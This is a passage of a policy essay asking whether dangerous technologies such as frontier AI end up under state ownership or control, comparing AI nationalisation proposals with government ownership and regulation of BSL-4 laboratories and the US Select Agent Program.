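# Do dangerous technologies end up under state control? Biosafety laboratories, know-your-customer rules and frontier AI

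## What does it mean to nationalise a technology?

Nationalisation is the transfer of a private business or asset into government ownership. Governments have nationalised railways, coal mines, banks and oil fields. In 2026 people in American politics and business began to argue openly about nationalising the few companies that build the most capable AI models, above all OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude.

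The companies supplied much of the argument themselves. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from the general public because, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*, the company thought the model too good at finding weaknesses in software. By November Anthropic was offering one underlying model under two names. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations that want Mythos for security or biomedical work have to apply (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). On 30 November the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up with development (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026).

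Some prominent people doubt that private companies should control AI if it is so dangerous, or at least want the government to own a share of those companies. President Donald Trump said on 5 June that the government might take equity stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* (Lichtenberg, 2026) discusses that remark alongside a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders had announced three days earlier, which would take half the stock of the largest AI firms. Alex Karp, who runs the defence-software company Palantir, said that week that he had spent six months telling other technology executives "we're going to be nationalized". By October, the journalist Spencer Ackerman was calling for nationalisation in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026), which described AI as a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs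 should not control.

Others think the idea is bad or unlikely to happen. David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, dismissed government equity as a "stupidity tax" (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*). In R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer wrote that every major technological revolution eventually brings calls for central management or public ownership, and that the argument for them never changes. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that he has thought about nationalisation and that it "doesn't seem super likely on the current trajectory", Futurism reported.

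### Ownership and control

People use "nationalise" to mean several different things. Sanders's bill would impose a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI companies, payable in shares, and put the shares in a public fund with votes, board seats and dividends. Altman has floated something much smaller. *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026) describes a plan for leading AI companies to give US sovereign funds 5% of their equity. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) proposes full nationalisation if the two companies fail in the financial markets, with the government turning them into national laboratories under democratic control.

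Only the last of these is nationalisation in the strict sense, because it is the only one in which the whole business changes hands. Commentators use the word more loosely. Sacks applied it to Sanders's half share. Lichtenberg applies it to the Trump administration's existing holdings in roughly 20 private companies, a count that comes from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Those holdings include ordinary shares, warrants (rights to buy shares later at a set price) and "golden" shares, which typically carry a veto over certain company decisions. The loose usage causes trouble with golden shares, for example, because they can be worth almost nothing as property and still let a government block a merger.

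We therefore need a second term, state control, which is the government's power to decide who may carry out an activity, how, for whom and whether it continues, whoever owns the business. A government can have extensive control without owning anything, or own a great deal and control very little of it.

The word "public" can also cause confusion, because calling a company public means that investors can buy its shares on a stock exchange, not that the state owns it. Anthropic became a public company in November 2026, less than two weeks before the essay that Lotz (2026) covered in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. A government wanting to take the company over would now have to deal with many more shareholders.

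### Five questions to ask of any dangerous activity

To work out who controls a technology, it is more useful to ask five narrower questions: who owns it, who may use it, who inspects it, who can stop it, and who decides what it is used for.

Take an American airport that belongs to a private company. (Such airports are rare, since cities and counties own most of the large ones, but they exist.)

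The company owns the airport. It collects the landing fees and the rent from the shops, and it can sell the airport.

The federal government largely decides who may use an airport. Screeners from the Transportation Security Administration, who are federal employees, decide whether each passenger gets past the checkpoint, and the airport's owner cannot exempt a passenger from screening. Airlines also need federal certificates before they can carry anyone.

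Federal officials also do the inspecting. They check the runways, the fire engines and the checkpoint itself.

An airport's owner can close it if it loses money, and the Federal Aviation Administration can halt flights for safety or security, as it did nationwide on 11 September 2001.

The owner still mostly decides what the airport is used for, including whether to try to attract holiday airlines or cargo carriers and whether to build a second terminal.

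If the government bought the airport overnight, the first answer would change, and the last probably would too. The other three would hardly change, and a passenger arriving the next morning would notice nothing, because the government already ran the parts of the airport that worried it. Conversely, when Qatar's sovereign wealth fund bought a fifth of London's Heathrow airport in 2012, Qatar gained no say over whom British airport security lets through.

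For AI, the power to decide whether, when and to whom a model is made available is what policy writers call release authority. It covers both who may use a model and who can stop it. Two proposals would give governments some of this power without changing who owns the companies. In an essay quoted in Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that frontier models should go through rigorous testing and that their release "should be blocked or reversed" if they fall short. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan bill in the House of Representatives, would let the Department of Homeland Security order top AI companies to shut down or slow models that it considers too dangerous, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026).

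### From reporting duties to full ownership

Governments can exert some control over a private business in many ways, most of which fall well short of buying it. The table is ordered roughly from least to most intrusive.

| Measure | What the government can do | Control question it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting duty | Make the company hand over information | Who inspects it |
| Inspection | Go and look for itself | Who inspects it |
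| Licensing | Ban the activity except for those to whom it has given permission | Who may use it; who can stop it |
| Priority access | Put its own orders ahead of other customers' | Who may use it |
| Direction of operations | Tell the company what to make, and for whom | Who decides what it is used for |
| Part ownership | Hold some of the shares, with or without votes | Who owns it |
| Full ownership | Hold the whole business and appoint its managers | Who owns it, and potentially all the rest |

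The United States has already applied some of the lighter forms of state control to AI. President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order used the 1950 Defense Production Act to make developers of powerful models report safety-test results and details of their large computing clusters (The Cairo Review, *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*). Trump revoked that order in January 2025. His June 2026 order is closer to inspection, but it is voluntary. Developers can give federal agencies confidential access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, asks for heavier inspection by evaluators who work inside the company and have much the same access as its employees.

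U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would go further than either order. It would require developers of the largest models to join a testing programme at the Department of Energy and to give the department, on request, their code, training data and model weights, the numbers a model learns in training and runs on. Any developer that released a model without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. This falls just short of licensing, because developers would have to take part in the tests before release but their models would not have to pass. The bill would also require the programme to draw up options for dealing with artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that at least matches people at most tasks and could escape their control, including "potential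 nationalization or other strategic measures".

Governments already use priority access and direction of operations in defence contracting. In an AI company, priority access might mean that military work gets computing capacity before commercial work does, and direction of operations might mean that officials decide which versions of a model the company builds for classified use.

An important flaw in the table is that its last two rows measure ownership while the first five measure power, and the two do not rise together. A government with 5% of OpenAI and no vote would sit near the bottom of the table, yet have less say over OpenAI's models than a licensing office with no shares. Sanders's 50% stake, with board seats, would give the government more say. To judge a claim that a government is "taking over" an AI company, we therefore need to know both how much of the company the government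 owns and how much it decides.

Soft nationalisation means movement along the upper rows, as the state gradually gains control over companies that stay privately owned. The Cairo Review divides the process into stages. First, the state gains visibility through reporting and testing. Next comes conditional permission, where the state has a say over risky releases, and then operational integration, where company and state work together on classified projects. Formal seizure goes further than any of these stages.

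The term "soft nationalisation" is useful only where state controls accumulate on the same few companies until those companies no longer make the important decisions alone. Food-safety law is also state control over private companies, but nobody calls it soft nationalisation. Nothing in the definition requires soft nationalisation to become hard, although the term hints that it eventually will. Controls can stop accumulating, be reversed, or stay at the same level for fifty years.

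### Why laboratories and banks

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, so last year's frontier model may be ordinary now. Lawmakers who want a fixed cutoff therefore have to choose one. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill sets it at 10^26 computing operations used in training, whereas the June 2026 order has agencies set a threshold through a classified benchmarking process, as the Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) describes.

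A biosafety level 4 (BSL-4) laboratory has the highest level of containment and handles pathogens, such as Ebola virus, that often have no vaccine or treatment. Researchers wear sealed suits with their own air supply or handle them inside closed cabinets, and the building filters the air that leaves it.

Know-your-customer (KYC) rules require a business to identify its customers, judge how risky they are and watch what they do. Banks, the main example, must check who is opening an account and tell the government about any payment that looks like money laundering.

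Pathogen research, banking and frontier AI are all dual-use, meaning useful for both beneficial and harmful ends. Work on how a virus spreads can help someone design a vaccine or a weapon, and a bank transfer can pay a nurse or a terrorist. A model that finds holes in software can help defenders fix them or attackers exploit them. Banning a dual-use technology outright would give up too many of its benefits, and free access is too dangerous, so governments have had to find something in between.

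Governments have spent decades working out what to control in the two older fields. Biosafety rules govern laboratories, the materials stored in them and the people who have access. Financial rules govern customers, and they require banks to do much of the monitoring. Both approaches can be applied to frontier AI. A company can guard a model's weights on its own servers much as a laboratory guards a vial, and it sells access to strangers over the internet much as a bank opens accounts. Anthropic's application procedure for Mythos is already a customer check of sorts. Neither approach works well on an open-weight model, because anyone can download the weights and run them.

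### Two versions of the claim

People who expect governments to take over AI usually have in mind the atomic bomb, which the US government built and has owned ever since. Their expectation rests on a general claim about dangerous technologies. The strong version of the claim is that the state ends up owning them, and the weak version is that the state ends up controlling them.

Evidence for one version may not support the other. For example, a government that buys shares for the dividends and does not interfere with management has moved towards the strong version but not the weak one.

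Motive also matters to the strong version, which claims that danger drives the state to take ownership. Sanders wants the public to share in the profits of AI, while Schneier on Security considers a commercial failure. Either plan could put an AI company in government hands, but neither would show that danger was the reason. Of the three, only Ackerman's argument, which involves a weapon of mass destruction, fits the strong version. A technology that could kill a great many people would count against the strong version if it had stayed in private hands for decades while the government, fully aware of the danger, made no move to buy it.

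The weak version, by contrast, is too easy to satisfy. Governments regulate even hairdressing, so if any rule counts as control, every technology ends up under state control and the claim is trivial. A version worth testing would require that the government can decide who may use the technology and can stop the activity over the owner's objection. A duty to file reports does not meet this standard, and neither does the 30-day review in the June 2026 order, which a company may decline. The AI Kill Switch Act, if Congress passed it, would let the government stop the activity but leave companies to decide who may use the technology.

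## Who owns the highest-containment laboratories?

Governments own most of the laboratories that work on the deadliest pathogens. Ownership alone does not establish the strong version of the claim, that the state ends up owning dangerous technologies, because a government may have built its laboratories rather than taken them over. Whether these laboratories are a precedent for AI companies depends on how governments came to own them.

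### What biosafety level 4 requires

The World Health Organization (WHO) and the main American health agencies sort microbes into four risk groups, which Garbuglia, Zulian and colleagues (2026) describe in *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories*. Group 1 microbes do not make healthy adults ill. Group 2 microbes cause disease that is rarely serious and often treatable. Group 3 microbes can kill the person who catches them but pose little risk to the wider community, and there may be a treatment. Group 4 microbes threaten the community as well, and there is usually no vaccine or treatment.

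A laboratory's biosafety level roughly corresponds to the risk group of the microbes it handles, but the right level also depends on the work. Growing a large quantity of a bacterium can call for a higher level than testing a patient's sample for it.

At BSL-1, researchers work on an open bench, much as in a school science lesson. BSL-2, which suits microbes such as salmonella, adds restricted access and ventilated cabinets for work that might produce droplets. BSL-3 is for serious diseases that can spread through the air, such as tuberculosis. A BSL-3 laboratory is separated from other rooms by two sets of doors, and fans keep its air pressure lower than outside, so any leak draws air in.

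BSL-4 goes further and keeps the researcher from sharing the same air as the pathogen. Researchers wear sealed suits kept at a higher pressure than the room, so air blows outwards if a suit tears. A few laboratories instead use a chain of sealed cabinets, which researchers reach into through fitted gloves. The building filters the air that leaves, sterilises its liquid waste with heat or chemicals, and has a backup generator that takes over if the power fails. A Texas Public Radio (2017) reporter who visited the BSL-4 laboratory in San Antonio saw a submarine-like door with seals that inflate once it shuts. Someone sits in a control room whenever anyone is inside.

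All this makes even a small laboratory expensive. In 2015 the BSL-4 laboratory in Lyon, France, doubled its floor space by adding 200 square metres. The extension cost €11 million, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin, a French medical newspaper, which works out at €55,000 a square metre. Before the extension, maintenance closed the laboratory for eight weeks in every 18 months. The much larger Galveston National Laboratory in Texas cost $167 million, but *New Galveston National Laboratory*, a page by the engineering firm IMEG, shows that this also paid for many BSL-2 and BSL-3 rooms. A 2017 survey of four American BSL-4 laboratories, cited by Clinical Trials Arena, put running costs at between $8 million and $13 million a year.

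### How many there are, and whose

Nobody keeps a complete world register of BSL-4 laboratories, and counts vary widely. Muluneh and colleagues give the highest recent count, 110 laboratories in 34 countries, which Garbuglia and colleagues compare with a WHO count of 43. King's College London's *Global BioLabs Report 2023* lists 69 laboratories in 27 countries, of which 51 were operating, three were under construction and 15 were planned. Counts differ partly because countries have no clear common definition of BSL-4 and some laboratories could step up to that level only in a crisis, according to Popular Science's *Regardless of COVID-19’s origins, experts say it’s time to tighten up biosecurity*. Even within the United States, estimates for 2008 ranged from five laboratories to 12, although the higher figure included some that were unfinished or unconfirmed.

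The King's College London figures are the most useful on ownership, because the researchers identified the owners of 66 of the 69 laboratories they studied. They also identified the owners of 57 laboratories that call themselves "BSL-3+", which are BSL-3 laboratories with extra precautions for riskier work, often on bird flu.

| Owner | BSL-4 laboratories | BSL-3+ laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| Government, for public health | 41 | 25 |
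| Government, mainly for defence | 13 | 3 |
| Universities | 10 | 25 |
| Private | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 66 | 57 |

By this count, governments own 54 of the world's 66 BSL-4 laboratories, about four-fifths, and two are privately owned. The true public share is higher, because many of the universities that have these laboratories are also public. National Academies data for 2011 show two American universities with working BSL-4 laboratories, the University of Texas Medical Branch in Galveston and Georgia State University, both of which are state universities.

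Most BSL-4 laboratories diagnose suspected infections, study how pathogens behave or test vaccines and drugs, and the defence laboratories do much of the same work. We should therefore not treat the 41 public-health laboratories as disguised weapons sites.

### The private laboratory in San Antonio

The Texas Biomedical Research Institute, a non-profit organisation, owns the only private BSL-4 laboratory in the United States. It opened the laboratory in 2000, under its earlier name, the Southwest Foundation for Biomedical Research. Both federal funding and the institute's own money were short, so it built a simple laboratory of only 1,200 square feet (about 110 square metres). One of its senior scientists told the San Antonio Report that the simplicity was an advantage because the laboratory has needed few repairs. By 2017 the laboratory had been running around the clock for five years and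 had a backlog of more than two years of work.

The laboratory is private, but its owner's main customer is the government. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which pays for much of American medical research, supplied 65% of the institute's funding in 2019 and 46% in 2023, according to a later article in the San Antonio Report. The institute has also had steady work from BARDA, a federal agency that pays for the development of vaccines and treatments for emergencies. It has received about $46 million through BARDA subcontracts since 2015, according to *Bridging the valley of death*, a sponsored article in The Texas Tribune.

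That dependence gives the federal government influence over what the laboratory studies, but the influence is limited because the institute can seek other funders more easily than a government laboratory can. Its president, Larry Schlesinger, expected the NIH to become a political target and had already set out to find other sources of money when the Trump administration tried to cut NIH funding to research institutions in February 2025.

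The institute is expanding through a $210 million building programme. Bonds provide $132.8 million of the money, and donations and other private sources provide $40 million. The NIH, the city and the county have contributed a combined $25 million. The programme includes a new containment building, due in June 2028, which a filing with the Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation describes as "privately funded, on private land for private use". Federal bodies seem comfortable with the arrangement. In October 2026 Texas Biomed (2026) announced an agreement with MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a federally funded research centre, to plan how future biodefence research should operate.

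### The laboratory that changed hands

The Jean Mérieux laboratory in Lyon also began as a private project. Charles Mérieux, an industrialist from a family of vaccine makers, paid 50 million francs (about €7.6 million) for it through his foundation. Hervé Raoul, the laboratory's director, told Le Quotidien du Médecin that Mérieux wanted it to help the developing countries where diseases such as Ebola occur, and believed that richer countries might one day need it too. The Mérieux Foundation at first ran it with the Institut Pasteur, a private non-profit research institute. In January 2004 the foundation handed it to Inserm, the French state's medical research institute.

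The reason for the handover is less certain. A timeline by Inserm (2017) records that Inserm received the laboratory and its equipment, and that the state had made it responsible for running them, but does not explain why. The timing suggests a practical reason. Mérieux had died in 2001, and the laboratory needed money every year (€1.5 million excluding salaries by 2009, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin). The American anthrax letters of 2001 and the SARS outbreak of 2003 had also given rich countries a reason to want a national laboratory that could quickly identify an unfamiliar virus.

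Nothing suggests that the state forced the foundation to hand over the laboratory. In 2004, the year of the handover, President Jacques Chirac approved a plan to help China build a replica of the Lyon laboratory in Wuhan. The plan became the pet project of Charles's son Alain Mérieux, according to Mediapart, a French investigative news site. The family would have been unlikely to go straight into partnership with a state that had just seized its laboratory.

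Accounts also differ on what Inserm took over. Le Quotidien du Médecin describes a transfer of management, while Inserm's timeline includes the laboratory itself in the transfer. If Inserm did become the owner, Lyon fits the definition of nationalisation, since a private asset moved into government ownership. It would be an unusual example, because the former owner was a charity, and the transfer relieved it of a running cost rather than depriving it of a profit.

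The change in control was larger than the change in money. Inserm opened the laboratory to outside researchers and now chooses which research programmes may use it, though companies can still buy time there. Inserm answers to other parts of the French state, including the medicines regulator and the domestic intelligence service. *INSERM*, a page from the European virus collection EVAg, describes the laboratory as the only one in France authorised to receive samples infected with group 4 pathogens.

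### Why governments own so many

Cost does little to explain who owns BSL-4 laboratories. A drug company that can afford a factory can afford a BSL-4 laboratory, particularly a small one. Roughly half of the laboratories whose size King's College London could establish cover less than 200 square metres. The Texas institute built one on a tight budget.

The BSL-3+ column in the table is a rough test of whether cost keeps private owners out. These laboratories are generally cheaper than BSL-4 laboratories, so if cost were the obstacle, we would expect many more to be privately owned. Universities own 25 of the 57 BSL-3+ laboratories, compared with ten of the 66 BSL-4 laboratories, but private owners have only four at BSL-3+. This suggests that something besides construction cost deters companies, although BSL-3+ has no agreed definition and the laboratories chose the label themselves.

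A better explanation is that companies see little profit in the work. Filippa Lentzos, a biosecurity researcher at King's College London, told Clinical Trials Arena that private companies would not get the financial return they wanted. Ebola and Marburg outbreaks are rare and mostly strike poor countries, so a company that develops a treatment has few patients able to pay for it. The Texas laboratory has a long queue, but much of the demand comes from government agencies.

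The private money that did go into BSL-4 laboratories supports this explanation, because much of it came from charitable donors who wanted the research done and did not need a profit. A foundation built the Lyon laboratory, and a non-profit institute built the one in San Antonio. In Galveston, the Sealy and Smith Foundation, which exists solely to benefit the University of Texas Medical Branch (UTMB), paid for most of the university's first BSL-4 laboratory, according to UTMB.

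Governments wanted these laboratories for their own reasons. Before 1990 the United States had only two working BSL-4 laboratories, at the Army's research institute for infectious diseases in Fort Detrick, Maryland, and at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta. *Oversight Without Obstruction*, which draws on a report by Congress's auditors, counts three more by 2000 and another ten built, under way or planned after the attacks of September 2001. As part of that expansion, Congress directed the NIH to find a site for a national biocontainment laboratory, according to the Texas Medical Center, and the search led to the $167 million building in Galveston.

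Other countries expanded for similar reasons, though usually with public health ahead of defence. Between the start of the COVID-19 pandemic and early 2023, nine countries announced plans for 12 new BSL-4 laboratories, and five of those countries had never had one. The laboratories are partly a form of insurance. During the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014 and 2015, the Lyon laboratory identified the virus behind the outbreak and tested every suspected case in France, all of which were negative. A country may go years without needing that service and then need it within hours. It is hard to run a business on such unpredictable demand, so the state pays for the service, much as it does for a fire brigade.

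The last explanation, and the one that matters most to the strong version, is that governments own these laboratories because they are afraid to leave them in private hands. There is little sign of this. A government with that fear would have banned private BSL-4 laboratories or bought them out, but the United States has sent work to one for a quarter of a century. Private organisations have joined states in building BSL-3 and BSL-4 laboratories, and construction has sped up sharply since 2001 (Peters 2021). Fear did lead governments to tighten the rules for everyone who handles dangerous pathogens, which increased their control without changing who owned the laboratories. Smallpox is the main exception, because WHO's members agreed to confine the known stocks of the virus to two state laboratories.

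### Has a government ever seized one?

No government is known to have seized a BSL-4 laboratory from a private owner. The closest case is in Lyon, where a foundation appears to have handed over its laboratory willingly.

This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because if only two of 66 laboratories are private, governments have had very little to seize. We cannot tell what they would have done with 30 private laboratories run by companies that resisted inspection. The San Antonio laboratory is more informative because the government had a choice there. The laboratory handles viruses that could kill a great many people, and federal officials have known what it does since 2000. It remained private even after the anthrax letters, when fear of biological attack was at its height. This counts against the strong version, although it is only one laboratory.

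The rest are publicly owned mostly because public bodies wanted them for their own work, set them up and took responsibility for running them. Funding alone does not quite explain ownership. In Galveston, a private foundation paid for most of one laboratory and the federal government paid part of the cost of another, but both belong to a university that is part of the state of Texas.

Governments ended up owning BSL-4 laboratories mainly because hardly anyone else wanted to. That reason does not apply to frontier AI, which private companies built with investors' money and sell to anyone willing to pay. A government that wants to own a frontier AI company will have to seize it or buy it, and the four-fifths figure is almost no evidence of whether governments are inclined to do that.

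### Has state ownership made the work safer?

There are too few private BSL-4 laboratories to compare their accident rates with those of public ones, so we cannot use those rates to test the common assumption, among people who want dangerous technology in public hands, that it will be safer there. Accident records are also poor. Garbuglia and colleagues point to a lack of mandatory reporting and think the true number of accidents is probably higher than the known one. They cite a study of 309 laboratory infections and escapes between 2000 and 2021, at all levels of containment, which attributed 69.3% to staff getting procedures wrong, something government employees can do as easily as anyone else.

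State-run laboratories have had serious failures. In 2003, a SARS infection happened in a military BSL-4 laboratory in Taiwan. But most of the best-known failures involve pathogens that do not require BSL-4, so they are evidence about state-run laboratories in general rather than BSL-4 laboratories in particular.

In the gravest case, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators in September and October 2001, killing five people and making 17 others ill. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist who worked on anthrax vaccines at the Army's Fort Detrick institute, and that he had acted alone. Ivins died by suicide in 2008, before prosecutors could bring charges, so no court tested the evidence. In 2011 a National Research Council committee found that the science alone could not establish where the spores had come from.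 A panel of psychiatrists and other experts, which accepted the FBI's conclusion, found that Ivins's medical history should have ruled out a security clearance, and that the Army had missed it.

If the FBI was right, a trusted employee of a government laboratory carried out the deadliest biological attack in modern American history. State ownership did not prevent it, because the checks on employees had failed.

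Problems with staff also closed a second laboratory at Fort Detrick, an NIH facility that does BSL-4 work. In April 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services stopped all research there, saying the conduct of contract staff had damaged the laboratory's safety culture. The government owned the building but had hired a private company to do much of the work inside.

Other failures came from bad procedures. In May 2015 a private laboratory in Maryland discovered that supposedly dead anthrax spores from the Army were alive. Investigators traced them to Dugway Proving Ground, an Army site in Utah, and found that over roughly a decade the military had sent live spores to nearly 200 laboratories, some abroad. Nobody is known to have fallen ill. A Defense Department review found that the military's laboratories had no common, scientifically tested standard for making sure the spores were dead,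 and a later Army investigation criticised complacent leadership at Dugway.

The CDC, which writes much of the safety guidance that other American laboratories follow, had made similar mistakes a year earlier. Its staff failed to inactivate anthrax properly. In a separate case, they sent a sample of mild bird flu to a Department of Agriculture laboratory without noticing that a much deadlier strain had contaminated it, and the receiving laboratory discovered the contamination.

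A containment failure at Pirbright, in southern England, involved both a public and a private owner. The government's Institute for Animal Health shared the site and its drains with Merial, a private vaccine company. In August 2007 foot-and-mouth disease, which is devastating to cattle but rarely infects people, broke out on nearby farms. Investigators traced the virus to the site and concluded that it had probably leaked from a damaged wastewater pipe, but they could not say for certain which organisation it came from.

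The pipe belonged to the public institute. An independent review by Brian Spratt, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, found that the institute, Merial and the environment ministry had known for several years that the old pipes needed replacing, and had discussed it at length without finding the money. The ministry licensed and inspected work on animal diseases at Pirbright, but it was also one of the institute's biggest customers, so it had reasons not to inspect too strictly or close anything down. A further review, by the former health and safety chief Bill Callaghan, recommended giving the inspections to the Health and Safety Executive, which was not a customer of the institute.

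State ownership creates a conflict of interest in enforcing the rules. An official who shuts down a government laboratory may be halting a colleague's programme or exposing a minister's failure to pay for repairs, an embarrassment that officials don't risk when they punish a private laboratory. Governments that own BSL-4 laboratories have not always written strict rules for them either. King's College London found that only one of the 27 countries that had or planned a BSL-4 laboratory in 2023 had comprehensive laws on overseeing dual-use research.

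In July 2019 the CDC, which belongs to a different department from the Army, suspended work on the most dangerous pathogens at the Army's institute at Fort Detrick. Its inspectors had found that the institute could not reliably decontaminate its wastewater and that some staff were not following safety procedures. A flood had wrecked the institute's old sterilisation plant the year before. The Army could not overrule the decision, and did not get full permission to resume until the following spring. The CDC acted under the Select Agent Program, the federal registration scheme for dangerous pathogens, which also gave it the power to suspend such work at the private laboratory in San Antonio.

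## How do states control pathogen research they do not own?

The power that the CDC used against the Army in 2019 covers every American laboratory that holds select agents, which are pathogens and toxins on a federal list. The federal government owns few of these laboratories. It also sets conditions on research grants and restricts the export of some biological know-how. These controls constrain private laboratories considerably, but they leave a gap for privately funded work on unlisted pathogens.

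### How the Select Agent Program works

The list names several dozen viruses, bacteria and toxins, including Ebola virus, anthrax and ricin, that could severely threaten people, animals or crops. The CDC handles the threats to people, and the Department of Agriculture's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) handles those to animals and plants. Stricter security rules apply to Tier 1, the agents with the greatest risk of deliberate misuse.

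Anyone who wants to possess, use or transfer a select agent must first register, and may then work only with the agents on the registration. *Catching bugs* (Anderson-Samways and Acharya, 2023), a study of the select agent programme's lessons for AI, reasonably treats registration as a licence, since knowingly holding a select agent without it can bring up to five years in prison. Applicants must write plans for preventing theft, protecting staff from infection and responding to accidents, and inspectors visit before work can start. Former CDC officials told Anderson-Samways and Acharya that some laboratories never get past this stage.

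The FBI checks everyone who will have access to select agents. The law excludes, among others, people with serious criminal convictions, fugitives and unlawful drug users. According to the Federal Select Agent Program's annual report, there were 8,902 active clearances in 2024, and the programme denied access to 18 people. A search of criminal records would probably not have stopped Bruce Ivins, because the warning signs were in his medical history. Laboratories with Tier 1 agents must now also assess their own staff's suitability before and after giving them access.

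Before a laboratory can send a vial to another laboratory, the CDC or APHIS must approve the transfer. The recipient must already have a registration that covers the agent, and must report the vial's arrival. A hospital that finds anthrax in a patient's blood, for example, is exempt from registration if it reports the finding and promptly destroys the sample or sends it to a registered laboratory.

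Federal inspectors return every three years, when a laboratory's registration comes up for renewal, and when a laboratory wants to add an agent. They also investigate serious incidents and make spot checks, often unannounced. They carried out 196 inspections in 2024. The Federal Select Agent Program aims to send each laboratory its final inspection report within 30 business days.

Even a registered laboratory needs separate approval for certain experiments, such as making a select agent resistant to drugs. Anderson-Samways and Acharya found that the programme had prevented about ten such experiments by late 2021.

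Inspectors who find repeated or serious problems can demand a corrective action plan. In urgent cases they can suspend work immediately, and the suspension can be as narrow as one agent, one scientist's projects or one room, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Severity Spectrum of Inspection Departures and Enforcement Actions*. As a last resort, the programme can revoke the registration. By 2016 it had suspended or revoked about ten registrations, when about 300 laboratories and other bodies were registered. In 2024 it suspended or revoked none. The annual figures don't show whether this was because laboratories behaved well or because inspectors were lenient, but they do show that none of the 273 releases reported that year led to illness or spread outside a laboratory.

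The programme had 230 registered bodies in 2024, of which only 13% were federal. Another 29% belonged to other levels of government, 36% were academic, 17% commercial and 5% otherwise private. About 50 companies and other private organisations therefore needed federal permission to keep their own pathogens.

### How the rules grew

In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, a laboratory technician in Ohio with links to white supremacists, ordered three vials of plague bacteria by post, using the letterhead of a laboratory that did not exist. The supplier sent them but grew suspicious when Harris rang to complain about the wait. Police found the vials in his car. Owning plague bacteria was legal, so prosecutors charged him with fraud.

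Congress responded in 1996 by ordering rules on transfers. From 1997, laboratories had to register if they shipped or received listed agents, but not if they only kept stocks they already had, such as plague.

After the anthrax letters of 2001, investigators had no complete register of who held anthrax. Within weeks Congress barred certain groups of people from possessing select agents. The Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act of 2002 then extended registration to possession and use, introduced the FBI checks and added agents that threaten crops and livestock. President Barack Obama ordered the creation of Tier 1 in July 2010, five months after the FBI closed the anthrax case.

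In response to these shocks, the federal government extended its control from shipments of pathogens to possession of them, and then to the reliability of individual staff, but Congress did not take private laboratories into federal ownership. The FBI traced the anthrax letters to a laboratory that the government already owned, so taking over private ones would have made little sense as a response to that attack.

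### What the list leaves out

The rules apply to listed agents, and the United States has no separate federal licence for running a BSL-4 laboratory. A private owner who kept only unlisted pathogens in one would therefore not have to register with the programme. Only 3% of the registered bodies, or about seven, had a BSL-4 laboratory.

According to Anderson-Samways and Acharya, a list of known threats also cannot deal with new engineered pathogens, which they think pose the greatest biological danger. Reformers have proposed that inspectors judge the risk of each project instead, but the programme has not adopted the idea. The reason is unclear, though Anderson-Samways and Acharya suggest that the CDC may lack the expertise or may fear being blamed if it misjudged a risk. Someone with the right skills can also build some viruses from synthetic DNA without obtaining a sample, which is why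 governments have become interested in screening DNA orders.

The programme also depends on people coming forward to register. Since 2003, federal authorities have learned of at least 100 cases of select agents being found at places not registered to hold them.

The best-known unlicensed laboratory of recent years, in Reedley, California, apparently held no select agents. Jesalyn Harper, a city code enforcement officer, found it in December 2022 after noticing a garden hose that led her there, Han reported in the South China Morning Post. It contained thousands of vials of biological material, according to ABC30's *Man found guilty on 12 counts for running illegal biolab in Reedley*. The CDC identified potentially infectious agents there, Newsweek reported, including HIV, hepatitis B and C, malaria, dengue and the virus that causes COVID-19, none of which is a select agent.

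The CDC, citing protocol, did not test the unlabelled vials. According to the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, local officials also reported finding a refrigerator labelled "Ebola" with samples inside. The officials destroyed the contents before anyone had tested them, so nobody knows whether the label was accurate.

No federal programme paid to clean the place up, either. According to the office of Rep. Jim Costa, the local congressman, the city and county relied on a decades-old city ordinance and spent $350,000 on disposal, then had to fight a $30 million lawsuit over the materials they had destroyed. A court eventually dismissed the suit.

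In May 2026 a jury convicted the laboratory's operator, Jia Bei Zhu, on 12 counts, all concerning the fraudulent sale of COVID-19 tests and lying to the Food and Drug Administration (U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of California, *Guilty Verdict for California Biolab Operator*). Prosecutors had again used fraud law against someone with a private collection of pathogens, thirty years after Harris.

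In early 2026 law enforcement raided a suspected second laboratory, in a Las Vegas house owned by a company linked to Zhu. Howell (2026), in *Two Illegal Biolabs Reveal Gaps in U.S. Biosecurity*, argues that the two sites show the need for better oversight of biological research. The sites are stronger evidence that the government can miss a laboratory than that private scientists are doing BSL-4 work in secret, since hospitals routinely handle most of the pathogens that the CDC identified in Reedley. A city code enforcement officer found the Reedley laboratory, and without her the federal government might not have known about it.

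### Canada's broader licence

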